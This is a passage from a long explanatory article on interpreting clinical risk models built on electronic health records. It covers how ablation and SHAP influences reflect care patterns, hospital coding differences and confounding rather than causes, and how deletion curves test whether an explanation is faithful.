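Sicker patients have longer records. To measure how much longer, researchers need an assessment of health that does not come from the record. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) used the ASA class, a grade that an anaesthetist assigns before a procedure, partly by examining the patient. Class 1 means a healthy patient, and class 4 means a patient with a severe disease that constantly threatens life. For 10,000 patients at Columbia University's hospitals in New York, they counted the days with laboratory results and the days with medication orders in the year before the anaesthetic. The ratios below compare each class with class 1 and adjust for age, sex, emergency status, admission type, diagnosis and procedure.

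| ASA class | Days with laboratory results | Days with medication orders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.47 | 1.74 |
| 3 | 3.38 | 4.78 |
| 4 | 5.05 | 6.85 |

A classifier trained on such data will tend to give low scores to nearly empty records, which is usually right. But the amount of care is an imperfect measure of illness. Patients whose main diagnosis concerned pregnancy or childbirth averaged 6.3 days with laboratory results, compared with 5.2 for patients with circulatory disease.

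A record can also be almost empty because the patient died before staff could write much down. In *Bias Associated with Mining Electronic Health Records* (2011), Hripcsak, Knirsch and colleagues applied a published severity index for pneumonia to 18,715 cases from a New York hospital's database. Patients in the healthiest of the index's five classes died at almost twice the rate of those in the next class. The charts showed that some of these patients had arrived with severe pneumonia and died in the emergency department, with so few symptoms recorded that the index rated them healthy. Requiring a pneumonia code and, for inpatients, a discharge summary largely removed the anomaly but also removed about 90% of the cases.

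### When a test order predicts better than its result

An order for a test carries information before anyone knows the result. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, studied 669,452 patients seen at two large Boston hospitals in the year from July 2005. For 233 of 272 laboratory tests, having had the test was associated with whether a patient was alive three years after that year ended, after adjustment for age, sex and race. Tested patients were more likely to die for 211 of these tests and more likely to live for the other 22, which include cholesterol tests that doctors order at routine check-ups. Deleting an order for one of these 22 tests could raise a predicted risk, but the Stanford explanations would not show this because they list only deletions that lower the score.

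Agniel and colleagues then compared two kinds of information about each test. One was the result, including any flag for an abnormal value. The other was the timing, meaning the hour, the day of the week and the interval since the previous test of the same type. At least one kind improved predictions for 174 tests, and timing did better than the result for 118 of them (68%). White blood cell counts show how large the effect can be:

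| Result | Time of test | Three-year survival |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 am | 85.4% |
| Abnormally low | 4 pm | 93.0% |
| Abnormally high | 4 pm | 91.4% |
| Normal | Less than a day after the last one | 78.9% |
| Abnormally low | At least a year after the last one | 97.4% |
| Abnormally high | At least a year after the last one | 95.3% |

Doctors rarely order a blood count at 4 am, or twice within a day, unless they are worried. Most of the patients tested at night were probably in hospital already, but this explained only part of the difference. Much of the advantage of timing came from the interval between tests. When the researchers used a single test and no interval, the hour was the best single predictor for 104 types of test, and the result was the best for 106. The models were deliberately simple and covered one type of test at a time, so they do not show that timing would outperform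 results in a model that uses the whole record.

Researchers can easily mistake such patterns for biology. According to *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, researchers first attributed a daily cycle in the glucose levels of critically ill patients to the body clock. Later work found that staff had caused at least part of the cycle by sampling sicker patients more often.

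In *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021) tested how well a model can predict outcomes from clinicians' actions alone. They trained neural networks on 42.9 million admissions to 973 American hospitals, using demographic details, information about the hospital and the items charged on the first day. The charges show that someone ordered a troponin test, which detects heart damage, but not the result. For death in hospital, the AUROC was 0.89, compared with 0.95 for a published model that used full records from two hospitals. For readmission the figures were 0.71 and 0.77, and for long stays 0.82 and 0.86. The comparison is rough because the patients differed, and the charges model often had less than a full day of data. Still, much of the performance of models that use full records may come from following clinicians' decisions, which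 the paper calls "looking over clinician's shoulders".

A model that responds mainly to whether a test was ordered can mislead the doctor who ordered it. If she suspects a dangerous condition and the test comes back normal, she may rule the condition out while the model still returns a high risk. Deleting the order and rerunning the model would reveal the problem.

How much a model can learn from the pattern of testing depends on its design. In *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer*, Lübberstedt, Braitsch and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on 2.8 million laboratory values from 3,905 patients with multiple myeloma or ovarian cancer at a Munich hospital. It predicts which of 162 complications staff will newly record within about two years. They limited what it could learn from test ordering by using only 39 routine tests, averaging repeated values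 from the same day and filling in missing ones, so that it could not detect which tests staff had ordered on a given day.

The full model had a mean AUROC of 0.734, and a model that received only the number and spacing of measurements reached 0.649. Chance is 0.5, so measurement patterns alone achieve about 64% of the full model's gain over chance. When the researchers scrambled which test each input stood for, the AUROC fell to 0.57. They conclude that the full model depends on the values and not on how often patients were tested. The scrambling supports this, although it also produces off-distribution inputs, which can lower performance by themselves. The restricted model measures how much information the pattern contains, while the scrambling tests what the existing model uses. Retraining ablation and zeroing differ in the same way.

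### The patient with 19 scan visits

The Stanford model takes no laboratory results as input, and nearly all the codes it counts result from a clinician's decision. This helps explain why, for the false-positive patient who scored 0.909, the 19 scan visits had a larger influence (0.2239) than the cancer in the liver. The number of visits reflects how closely doctors were following the disease.

The 22 outpatient visits, the number of days with any visit, the two imaging procedures and the statistics on code counts also measure care activity. Together with the scan visits, they account for about 55% of the total influence on the list, though this figure is only a rough guide because the influences can overlap.

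As with the diabetes code, the record left after deleting the scan visits could fit three kinds of patient. The first is healthier and did not need scans. The second is just as ill but had the scans at another hospital or could not get them. The third had the same 19 scans at a hospital that files them under a different type of visit. The model gives all three the same score (0.685 or 0.727, depending on how Avati and colleagues calculated influence), although only the first has a lower risk. The shortened record is also odd because it still contains the procedure codes for the abdominal and leg scans.

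When scan visits have a large influence on a patient's score, a clinician can check the chart for a harmless explanation and discount the score if there is one. A clinical trial may require scans every few weeks, or a doctor may be checking whether a tumour removed years ago has returned. This patient's scans probably did not have a harmless explanation, because the cancer had spread to the liver. Avati and colleagues note that high-scoring false positives often had terminal illnesses or used a lot of care, so a palliative team might still have wanted to see them.

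The finding is also a warning when a tool is meant to find patients whom doctors have overlooked. A model that depends on scan visits gives higher scores to people who already receive attention, so an equally sick patient who lives far from the hospital and misses appointments will score lower. The Stanford procedure cannot show why, because it deletes only what the record contains and so cannot test the effect of a scan that never took place. Finding this kind of error requires adding codes or comparing the scores of equally ill patients who received different amounts of care.

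If a hospital only wants to rank its own patients for chart review, and its ordering habits are stable, the number of scans is a legitimate predictor. Agniel and colleagues argue that researchers should not dismiss data about the process of care as noise, because an order placed at 4 am reflects a doctor's judgement that often appears nowhere else in the record.

Studying the model cannot show how much of the 0.2239 is due to illness and how much to care, and the records may not be enough either. *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data* (2026) describes a formal limit on separating a patient's physiology from the decisions about what to measure. Testing every patient removes the doctor's choice and can make the separation possible. One sufficient condition is that the test fully captures the physiology that matters for the outcome and that every site uses the same assay. Scans ordered on suspicion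 do not meet this condition.

### Moving the model to another hospital

Whatever the patient's health, zeroing a code can be read as showing what the model would return at a hospital that never records that code. If a hospital files scans under another type of visit, the patient with 19 scan visits would get the lower score there with the same illness, and would drop off a list of patients who score at least 0.90.

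Zhou and colleagues show how badly a model can perform when it is moved to another hospital. In one of their examples, two features are copies of the same hidden quantity, which determines the outcome apart from some noise. The first hospital almost always records the second feature and almost never the first, so the best linear model there gives all its weight to the second. At a hospital with the opposite recording pattern, that feature is nearly always zero, and the model does no better than guessing the average outcome. The two features could be, for example, a diagnosis code for advanced cancer and a count of scan visits.

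The old model can also do worse than always guessing the average. In another of their examples, *Y* = *bX*₁ + *cX*₂ + noise and *X*₂ = *aX*₁ + noise, where *X*₁ and both noise terms have a variance of 1. If *b* = 3, *c* = 1 and *a* = −3, the two effects of *X*₁ cancel, so *Y* has a variance of only 2. If the new hospital never records *X*₁, the old model's prediction for *Y* is just *X*₂, and its mean squared error is 3² + 1 = 10, five times the error from guessing the average.

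Smaller differences in coding also cause errors that an explanation does not show. Suppose the diabetes model moves from the hospital that codes 160 of 200 cases to one that codes 80. It still returns 0.062 for patients without the code, but their true risk of death is 0.083. Among the 920 uncoded patients, it predicts 57 deaths instead of 76. Deleting the code from a coded patient's record still lowers the score by 0.238, so the explanations look the same at both hospitals.

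Agniel and colleagues warn that a survival model built on their data might be useful only at the two hospitals they studied. Lübberstedt and colleagues tested their model on MIMIC-IV without adjusting it. The AUROC for type 2 diabetes stayed at 0.65, and for kidney disease it fell only from 0.74 to 0.69. For fungal infections it fell from 0.75 to 0.56, and for bacterial infections from 0.66 to 0.56. The researchers link the uneven losses to differences in how hospitals are paid and in how they code, such as whether staff must add a second code for the pathogen. The model's inputs are laboratory values, but codes define its outcomes, so even a model with no codes among its inputs depends on coding habits. The MIMIC-IV patients were also acutely ill inpatients, however, and the researchers could not separate the effect of this difference from the effects of coding and payment.

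A hospital can correct for some of these differences. Zhou and colleagues prove that if both hospitals have the same kinds of patients and each omits codes at random, the best linear model for the new hospital can be calculated without knowing how many codes either one omits. The calculation needs only labelled records from the old hospital, unlabelled records from the new one, and, for each feature, the ratio between the two hospitals in how often it is above zero. But real omissions are seldom random. Sicker patients have more tests and orders, and in the sepsis example the cost of treatment affects who gets the code.

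## Whether an influential feature is a risk factor

Even if records were coded perfectly, an influence score would describe only how a model responds to an entry in a record, and Janzing and colleagues claim no more than this for ablation. Many researchers nonetheless treat the most influential features as risk factors for the disease. In *Exploring the potential and limitations of deep learning and explainable AI*, Coupland, Scheidwasser and colleagues (2025) report a recent surge in studies that use SHAP to look for risk factors and disease mechanisms.

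### The case for reading influence as evidence

Epidemiologists usually test one cause at a time, and only after someone suspects it. A model like Stanford's takes in thousands of features at once, and ablation ranks the codes in a record by influence within seconds. A flexible model can also pick up combinations of features that nobody thought to specify. Causes of a disease often help predict it, as high blood pressure does for heart disease. A researcher who starts with the most influential features should therefore come across real causes more often than one who picks candidates at random, and can then test them properly.

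*Revealing the impact of psychiatric comorbidities on treatment outcome in early psychosis* (Van Dee, Kia and colleagues, 2023) used a form of ablation in this way. The researchers trained a neural network to predict whether patients' symptoms would go into remission, using data from 66 patients in a trial of antipsychotic drugs. Of the network's 179 inputs, 48 were yes-or-no answers about other psychiatric conditions, such as depression or substance abuse. For each patient, the researchers flipped one answer at a time and reran the network. They calculated a condition's effect as the predicted chance of remission with "yes" minus the chance with "no". Unlike the Stanford procedure, this also adds conditions that the patient does not have.

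Most conditions lowered the predicted chance of remission. Current and recurrent depression lowered it most, typically by about 5 points. Suicidality in the past month and substance abuse in the past year raised it by about as much. Van Dee and colleagues suggest that suicidal patients may have more insight into their illness, which predicts remission, or may receive more intensive treatment. They do not conclude that being suicidal itself helps patients recover.

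The evidence is weak even as a description of the network. Only 13 patients were suicidal and 14 had abused substances. Adding the 48 answers raised the network's AUROC only from 0.66 to 0.67. Some flips also produce contradictory records. For example, changing "recurrent major depressive episode" to "no" can leave "recurrent major depressive episode with melancholic features" at "yes".

Even a more reliable result would need interpretation. Van Dee and colleagues list four reasons why a second condition might be associated with a worse outcome: the same genes may underlie both illnesses, or the condition may be a reaction to psychosis, a side effect of treatment, or an independent burden. The last is the only one for which they mention a possible benefit from treating the condition, and they found no studies that had tested this. The study therefore gives researchers a hypothesis but gives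 clinicians no reason yet to change treatment.

The evidence on interactions is better. Orsini, Moore and Wolk (2022), in *Interaction Analysis Based on Shapley Values and Extreme Gradient Boosting*, studied whether a healthy diet lowers mortality more in women than in men, using data on 47,770 Swedish adults, of whom 21,978 died over 20 years. To test the method, they simulated 1,000 studies for each of three sizes of difference between the sexes. They trained gradient-boosted trees without specifying any interaction, then compared the average SHAP values of people with and without a healthy diet, separately for each sex. The odds ratios below divide the odds of death with a healthy diet by the odds without one, so a lower ratio means a larger benefit.

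| True odds ratio, men | True odds ratio, women | SHAP found the larger benefit in women | Logistic regression with the interaction specified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.70 | 86% | 93% |
| 0.75 | 0.65 | 99% | 100% |
| 0.75 | 0.60 | 100% | 100% |

The trees did nearly as well as a regression whose designers knew what to look for. But guessing the direction would be right half the time, and SHAP values almost always show a difference in one direction or the other, even when the sexes do not differ. In the real data, the SHAP-based ratios were 0.72 for women and 0.74 for men, a difference that was not statistically significant in a conventional test (*p* = 0.156). Orsini and colleagues also chose diet and sex in advance. Their 11 features form 55 pairs, and a researcher who screened every pair would have to allow for false positives. The simulation did not include unmeasured causes of death,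 which are the main problem in hospital data.

### Predictors and causes

Schooling and Jones trace much of the confusion to the two meanings of "risk factor". It can mean a predictor, which helps identify who will fall ill, or a cause, which can be changed to alter who falls ill. Their main example is HDL cholesterol, long a standard predictor of heart disease. Drug companies developed a class of drugs, the CETP inhibitors, to act on it, but the class failed. Later studies found that HDL predicts the disease but does not cause it.

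A cause of illness can also be useless for predicting who falls ill. If every patient on a ward receives the same contaminated infusion, the infusion's code appears in every record and cannot separate the patients who fall ill from the rest. Training would give the code little or no weight, so its influence would be close to zero.

Arnold, Davies and colleagues (2020), in *Reflection on modern methods*, illustrate the difference between a predictor and a cause with blood clots in cancer patients. The builders of one published model chose two of twenty candidate features, tumour site and the level of D-dimer, a protein that appears in the blood once clotting has begun. D-dimer helps predict clots because it is a sign of clotting, but it does not cause them. Arnold and colleagues advise against even ranking the predictors in such a model, because the size and direction of each contribution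 depend on which other features the model includes.

Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, generalize the point using a framework by the statistician Galit Shmueli, which separates describing patterns, predicting outcomes and explaining causes. A model trained to predict learns the associations in its data, so even a perfectly faithful explanation of how it works describes those associations rather than causes. Better explanation methods therefore cannot solve the problem, which applies to simple regressions as much as to neural networks.

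### A drug that saves lives and raises the score

Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients are severely ill. Doctors give a drug to 90% of the severe patients and 10% of the mild ones. The drug lowers the risk of death from 30% to 20% in severe patients and does not change the 5% risk in mild patients.

| Group | Patients | Risk of death | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe, on the drug | 180 | 20% | 36 |
| Severe, not on the drug | 20 | 30% | 6 |
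| Mild, on the drug | 80 | 5% | 4 |
| Mild, not on the drug | 720 | 5% | 36 |

Of the 180 severe patients on the drug, 36 died, and 54 would have died without it, so the drug saved 18 lives. But a model that receives only the drug code predicts a 15.4% risk of death (40/260) for patients on the drug and 5.7% (42/740) for the others. Deleting the code lowers a treated patient's score by 9.7 percentage points, which makes the drug look dangerous.

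Severity leads doctors to prescribe the drug and also makes death more likely. Epidemiologists call this confounding by indication, because the confounder is the reason for the treatment. The model is accurate, because patients on the drug do die more often. Using a different replacement value does not help. Marginal removal gives the drug an influence of 7.2 points, and so does retraining without the code, which produces a model that predicts 8.2% for everyone.

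We can infer almost nothing about the drug's effect from its positive influence. With the same prescribing pattern, a drug with no effect would have an influence of 16.6 points. The drug would have to cut severe patients' risk from 30% to below 6% before its influence turned negative.

Adding a severity code to the model helps if the code is complete. The model then returns the true risks in the table, and deleting the drug from a severe patient's record raises the score from 0.20 to 0.30. If the hospital codes only 95% of severe cases, the drug still has an influence of +1.5 points in patients without the code, some of whom are severely ill, and −10 points in patients with it.

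*The Risks of Risk Assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2025) examines PREDICT, a model that New Zealand doctors use to estimate a patient's five-year risk of cardiovascular disease. It was built on data from more than 400,000 people. One feature records whether the patient takes medication for high blood pressure. For a 75-year-old woman who smokes and takes the medication, the model estimates a risk of 15%. Changing that entry alone to "no" lowers the estimate to 11%. Van Geloven and colleagues warn that this is no reason for her to stop taking the medication. People who take it probably have conditions that the model does not include, such as previously diagnosed hypertension, that led to the prescription and also raise their risk.

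The same caution applies to the drug rows in the Stanford report on the patient who scored 0.909. Doctors prescribe darbepoetin for anemia, so the entry may reflect a severity of illness that the cancer codes do not capture. Loratadine may reflect frequent contact with doctors or be noise. Either drug could have helped the patient, harmed them or done nothing, and the influences would not show which.

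### Pneumonia and asthma

Confounding by treatment can also make a dangerous condition look protective. In the mid-1990s, researchers compared several machine-learning methods for predicting death from pneumonia, which killed about 10% of the patients. They wanted to identify low-risk patients who could take antibiotics at home and high-risk patients who should go to hospital. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, recalls that a neural network was the most accurate, but that the team judged it unsafe and chose logistic regression.

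The warning came from another method in the comparison, which learned readable rules, including one that pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. This was true in the data because doctors regarded these patients as very high-risk, treated them aggressively and often admitted them to intensive care. Asthmatics also tended to seek help sooner. A hospital that sent them home because of their low scores would have withdrawn care that had helped lower their death rate.

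*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) returned to pneumonia with models designed to be both accurate and readable. According to a later talk abstract, AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, such a model showed the same false protective effect for chest pain and heart disease. The researchers believe that the 1990s neural network had learned these patterns too, but nobody had noticed because the rule-learning method had produced no rules about them.

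Ablation could have exposed the problem in the neural network, since deleting asthma from a patient's record would have raised the score. An analyst who followed the Stanford procedure would have missed it, because that procedure does not report deletions that raise the score. A hospital that wants to find such errors should report deletions that change the score in either direction and also examine patients with low scores.

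### Mediation, selection and the Table 2 fallacy

A feature's influence can also understate its effect on risk because the model includes a consequence of the feature. Chemotherapy can cause blood clots partly by changing the number of platelets in the blood. Suppose it raises the risk of a clot from 4% to 10%, and four of the six extra points come from its effect on platelets. If the model includes the platelet count, deleting chemotherapy leaves that count unchanged, so the influence is only two points. Epidemiologists call the platelet count a mediator because part of the effect occurs through it.

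During the COVID-19 pandemic, an analysis of more than 17 million British adults suggested that smokers were less likely to die of the disease than non-smokers. Van Geloven and colleagues think mediation is one likely reason, because the model also included respiratory diseases, which smoking causes. The original researchers had warned against a causal reading, but policymakers in France nearly excluded smokers from measures to protect vulnerable people.

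Features that are useful for prediction can therefore be the wrong ones for a causal question. Arnold and colleagues would keep platelet count in a model that predicts clots if it improves the forecast, but would leave it out when estimating the total effect of chemotherapy. For that estimate they would include age, sex, tumour site and tumour size, which can affect both the treatment decision and the risk of a clot. An algorithm can choose features for prediction by trial and error, but choosing them for a causal question requires knowing or assuming how the features affect each other.

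Selection is a problem for any model trained on hospital patients. Suppose kidney disease affects 200 of 10,000 young people and 600 of 10,000 old people. Half of those with the disease go to hospital, along with 2% of the other young people and 30% of the other old people.

| Age group | Admitted with kidney disease | Admitted without it | Share of inpatients with kidney disease |
|---|---|---|---|
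| Young | 100 | 196 | 34% |
| Old | 300 | 2,820 | 10% |

Old age triples the risk of kidney disease in the population, yet an old inpatient is much less likely to have it than a young one, because old people go to hospital for many other reasons. A model trained on inpatients would correctly lower its score for age. The same effect may explain why heart patients with obesity have lower mortality in several prediction models. Van Geloven and colleagues suggest that heart patients without obesity more often have another, possibly more dangerous cause for their condition, such as a genetic one, and gaining weight would not remove that cause.

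The common mistake of reading every coefficient in a model as an effect is called the "Table 2 fallacy". *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research* credits Daniel Westreich and Sander Greenland with popularising the term in 2013. It refers to the table in which medical papers list the adjusted coefficient of every feature in a regression. All the coefficients share one set of adjustments, which may be right for one feature and wrong for another. In the model for the effect of chemotherapy, the coefficient for tumour size is not its full effect, because a larger tumour also makes chemotherapy more likely and the model holds chemotherapy fixed. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data*, a primer for stroke researchers, recommends interpreting only the coefficient of the treatment under study.

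An ablation report is like Table 2 of an epidemiology paper, which usually lists adjusted risk estimates, but for a single patient. It gives the influence of each code with all the other codes held fixed.

A causal claim also needs a well-defined intervention, an action specific enough to have its own effect. In *Making predictions under interventions*, Lin, Poppe and colleagues (2024) caution that "reducing blood pressure through lifestyle" is not well defined, because diet and exercise probably have different effects. In a hospital record, removing an obesity code could stand for a diet, an operation or weight loss caused by cancer, and each would change the patient's risk differently. Other features, such as a history of bladder cancer or an age of 81, cannot be changed at all. The numbers in the Stanford tables are valid results about the model, but most do not correspond to anything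 a doctor could do.

### Tests against known causes

Researchers who simulate a disease write the rules that produce it, so they can compare an explanation with the true causes. Carriero and colleagues simulated hospital patients with suspected kidney disease. In their simulation, smoking caused hypertension, which caused kidney disease. Diabetes caused kidney disease and also led doctors to prescribe insulin, but the model did not receive the diabetes diagnosis. Age and kidney disease both made admission more likely.

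Carriero and colleagues trained gradient-boosted trees on 20,000 simulated patients. On another 100,000, the model was well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.80. The SHAP values ranked insulin first, although it had no effect on the kidneys, and smoking last, although it was a cause of the outcome. Higher age lowered the predicted risk, although it raised the true risk. The example shows that an accurate, well-calibrated model can produce these mismatches, but not how often they occur, because the researchers built it to contain them.

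In a broader test, Coupland and colleagues simulated 100,000 children from birth to age 16, with three kinds of adversity labelled Loss, SES and Dynamic, and wrote twelve rules that determined from these histories who developed disease. They then trained six types of model on each rule and examined SHAP values for a selection of them. The SHAP values matched simple rules, such as one in which early losses counted more than later ones, but matched less well as the rules became more complex.

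Under one rule, disease followed if a Dynamic event came before the first Loss event and no SES event occurred. The InceptionTime network learned this rule almost perfectly, with an average precision of 99.98%. Yet for a simulated child with the disease, the network's SHAP values for the Dynamic events were negative, as if those events protected the child. The rule used only features that the models received, so a hidden cause cannot explain this result. It probably occurred because a separate number for each event cannot express a rule about order. Coupland and colleagues did not test single deletion. It might have done better here, because removing the only Dynamic event before the loss would have prevented the disease.

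Hou, Rabbani and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Explainability of Machine Learning in Heart Failure Prediction*, used records from 7,333 American men, 4,799 of whom had heart failure. They ranked 33 clinical variables by their importance in gradient-boosted trees. They also applied algorithms that infer from patterns in the data which variables cause heart failure and which result from it. With one of these algorithms, importance had a rank correlation of 0.89 with causal strength among the causes and 0.90 among the effects. Important features were thus often closely linked to heart failure, but their importance did not show whether they were causes or effects.

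These correlations deserve little weight, because the causal strengths are estimates. One of the two algorithms identified age as the strongest cause of heart failure, and the other identified it as the strongest effect, which is impossible. Hou and colleagues also replaced the diagnosis with a score that a neural network had calculated from the same 33 variables, so none of those variables could be an effect of the score.

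A newer approach estimates causal effects directly. In *FADO*, Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026) trained a network on simulated tables of data with known causal rules. Given a new table, the network estimates how much the outcome would change if someone set each feature to a high value instead of a low one. In eight kinds of simulated data, its estimates had correlations of 0.79 to 0.98 with the true effects, compared with 0.34 to 0.64 for SHAP. The plain correlation between each feature and the outcome, which epidemiologists warn against treating as causal, did at least as well as SHAP in every setting.

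FADO does not solve the problem in the drug example. In one test, Flaxman and colleagues added a feature that had no true effect but was a noisy copy of a hidden common cause, much as a prescription can reflect unrecorded severity. In the linear version of the test, FADO estimated the feature's average effect at 0.75 standard deviations of the outcome, compared with 0.37 from ordinary regression. FADO also gave a large effect to a noisy copy of the outcome that the researchers had added to data from an e-mail marketing experiment. The hospital equivalent would be a code that staff enter because the patient is dying.

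FADO's estimates correlated at 0.85 with the measured treatment effects across 124 real randomised trials. This is a weak test of how it would perform on hospital records, because in a randomised trial the simple difference between the groups already estimates the effect. Flaxman and colleagues recommend the method for ranking features, not for estimating effect sizes. It handles up to 64 features, far fewer than the Stanford model has. Its results describe the process behind the data rather than any installed classifier.

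### Prediction under intervention

Doctors deciding whether to give a treatment need to know the patient's risk with it and without it. Van Geloven and colleagues call these potential risks, and estimating them is called prediction under interventions. Developers of a model for this purpose must specify the decision, which patients face it and when doctors make it. They must also measure the confounders and state the assumptions that allow a causal interpretation.

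Changing how an ordinary model handles treatment is not enough. If developers train only on untreated patients, the model again puts the 75-year-old woman's risk at about 11%, because people who do not take the medication are healthier to begin with. If they leave treatment out of the model's inputs, it predicts risk under current care. This happened in the pneumonia study, where asthmatics looked safe because they received intensive treatment.

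Inverse probability weighting can produce the right answer by counting each patient more heavily the less likely their treatment was. In the drug example, a severe patient on the drug had a 90% chance of receiving it and counts 1 / 0.9 = 1.11 times. A severe patient without the drug had a 10% chance of going without and counts 10 times. After weighting, the treated and untreated groups each represent 200 severe and 800 mild patients, and their death rates are 8% and 10%. This 2-point reduction is the drug's true average effect on the risk of death. The method fails where severity is missing from the records.

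Lin and colleagues compared three methods on data from 453,451 people in the PREDICT cohort: changing the model's inputs, as in ablation; estimating effects from the cohort by inverse probability weighting; and multiplying each person's predicted risk by an effect taken from published reviews. The table gives the relative risk after each change, so a value below 1 means a lower risk.

| Change | Changing the model's inputs | Weighting | Published reviews |
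|---|---|---|---|
| Stop smoking | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Lower blood pressure without drugs | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Start a blood-pressure drug | 1.12 | 1.16 | 0.73 |
| Lower cholesterol without drugs | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Start a cholesterol drug | 0.71 | 1.02 | 0.75 |

Changing the input gave roughly the right answer for smoking but the wrong direction for blood-pressure drugs. The figure for the drugs was 1.12 even on the assumption that they bring the patient's blood pressure down to 130. Changing only the drug entry, which is closest to ablation, gave 1.41. Someone who saw only the model's outputs could not tell which of the results to trust.

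Weighting also made blood-pressure drugs look harmful. Lin and colleagues call this implausible and attribute it to confounding they could not remove with their data. They do not assume the published effects are correct either, because trials may not match ordinary practice. *A scoping review of causal methods enabling predictions under hypothetical interventions* (Lin, Sperrin and colleagues, 2021), an earlier review, found only 13 relevant papers among about 5,000 and concluded that methods for validating such models were still at an early stage.

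Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025) argue in *Precision psychiatry* that some psychiatrists overstate the case when they call prediction models without causal foundations futile or even harmful. They say these models can be used to tell patients what to expect, select trial participants, and find people at high risk who could be offered a treatment already supported by good evidence. Their example is OxMIV, which estimates the risk of violent offending in people with severe mental illness so that clinicians can offer further assessment or support. They agree that choosing between treatments requires causal methods, and that entering a hypothetical treatment into a non-causal model does not give the risk under that treatment.

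The Stanford model fits their defence, because the palliative-care team needs to know who is likely to die, not which drug to stop. Its scores can do this without any causal claim, as long as nobody reads the accompanying feature influences as treatment advice.

### Statements that an influence score supports

The table pairs statements about a model with the causal claims that readers may mistake them for. The last column lists evidence that could support each causal claim.

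| Supported by the influence | Not supported by the influence | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting the darbepoetin entry lowers this patient's score. | Darbepoetin made this patient more likely to die. | A randomised trial, or a study that adjusts for the reasons doctors prescribe it |
| The model returns a lower risk for pneumonia patients with asthma. | Asthmatics with pneumonia can safely stay at home. | Their risk when treated at home |
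| Answering "yes" to current depression lowers the network's predicted chance of remission. | Treating depression would make remission more likely. | A trial of depression treatment in early psychosis |
| Smoking adds little to the score once the record contains hypertension. | Smoking does not cause kidney disease. | A study of smoking that does not adjust for hypertension |
| The model returns a lower risk of kidney disease for older inpatients. | Ageing protects the kidneys. | Data on the whole population, including people outside hospital |
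| The model's response to diet differs between men and women. | A healthy diet prevents more deaths among women. | A study designed in advance to test the difference |

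## How to check an ablation-based explanation

Turning an influence into a causal claim requires evidence from outside the model, but a claim about the model alone can also be wrong. If deleting a code lowers the score from 0.50 to 0.45, the code's influence is 0.05 by definition. However, a ranked list of such influences may not explain what produced the score, and checking whether it does requires more runs of the model.

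### Faithful and plausible explanations

*Benchmarking Interpretability in Healthcare Using Pattern Discovery and Disentanglement* defines a faithful interpretation as one that accurately represents the process behind a model's prediction. A plausible explanation only has to agree with what clinicians already believe. Nobody can read the process behind a prediction directly from a large network, so most tests of faithfulness change the input and compare the new output with what the explanation implies.

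Suppose a model starts at a risk of 0.05, adds 0.40 if the record contains at least ten scan visits, and adds 0.05 if it contains a liver cancer code. A patient with both scores 0.50. Here are two explanations of that score:

| Entry | Scan-led explanation | Cancer-led explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Scan visits | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Liver cancer | 0.05 | 0.40 |

The scan-led explanation is faithful, although an oncologist may find it odd because scans do not cause death. The cancer-led explanation is plausible but wrong, because deleting the cancer code lowers the score to 0.45, not 0.10. A palliative-care team given the cancer-led explanation would think the model recognises advanced cancer, and would not expect a score of 0.10 for a patient with the same cancer and few scans.

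### Deletion curves

The most common test of faithfulness deletes codes in the order of their supposed importance:

1. Rank the codes in a patient's record with the explanation method.
2. Delete the top code, rerun the model and note the score.
3. Delete the next code as well, rerun the model, and continue until no codes are left.
4. Plot the score against the share of codes deleted and calculate the area under the curve.
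5. Do the same with the codes in random order.

A good ranking makes the score fall early, so the area under the curve is small. Suppose the patient above also has a loratadine prescription, which the model ignores.

| Order of deletion | Start | After one | After two | After three | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scans, cancer, loratadine | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.142 |
| Cancer, scans, loratadine | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.258 |
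| Random order, on average | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.275 |

The cancer-led ranking beats random order even though it puts the two main entries in the wrong order. Beating random order is therefore a weak test, though it is the usual one. *TabSHAP* (2026) includes this comparison in a test on heart-disease data. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) reports that counterfactual explanations of 30 sales forecasts beat random order with *p* < 0.001. Such a *p*-value makes chance an unlikely explanation for the gap, but it doesn't show that the ranking is close to the best one.

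A companion test, insertion, starts from an empty record and adds codes from the top of the ranking down, so a good ranking makes the score rise early. The best ranking under one test may not be the best under the other. In the earlier example of a patient with two overlapping cancer codes and a heart failure code, the deletion curve falls fastest when heart failure is deleted first, because deleting one cancer code does not change the score. The insertion curve rises fastest when a cancer code is added first, because it adds 0.30 and heart failure adds only 0.20. An analyst who runs only the deletion test would approve a ranking that puts heart failure above cancer.

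A deletion test has to rerun the model at every step. *Feedback-Robust AI for Patient Knowledge Graphs* (2026) examines a shortcut that calculates deletion scores from stored outputs instead. The researchers compared a trained model that detects conditions such as a fast heart rate with a copy whose final part they had randomised. For a fast heart rate on an ECG, a rank-based deletion score was 0.253 for the trained model and 0.248 for the randomised one. A test that cannot separate the two models cannot show whether the evidence drives the prediction.

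### Why a deletion test favours its own kind of deletion

Single deletion ranks codes by how far the score falls when each one is set to zero. If the deletion curve also uses zeros, its first step repeats the measurement that produced the ranking, so no other method can produce a larger fall at that step. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) makes this point about Value Zeroing, a method for language models. In theory, Value Zeroing should set the upper limit on deletion and insertion tests that track the predicted probability, because it measures the same effect directly. The paper instead tracks how often the predicted class flips, which may weaken the advantage.

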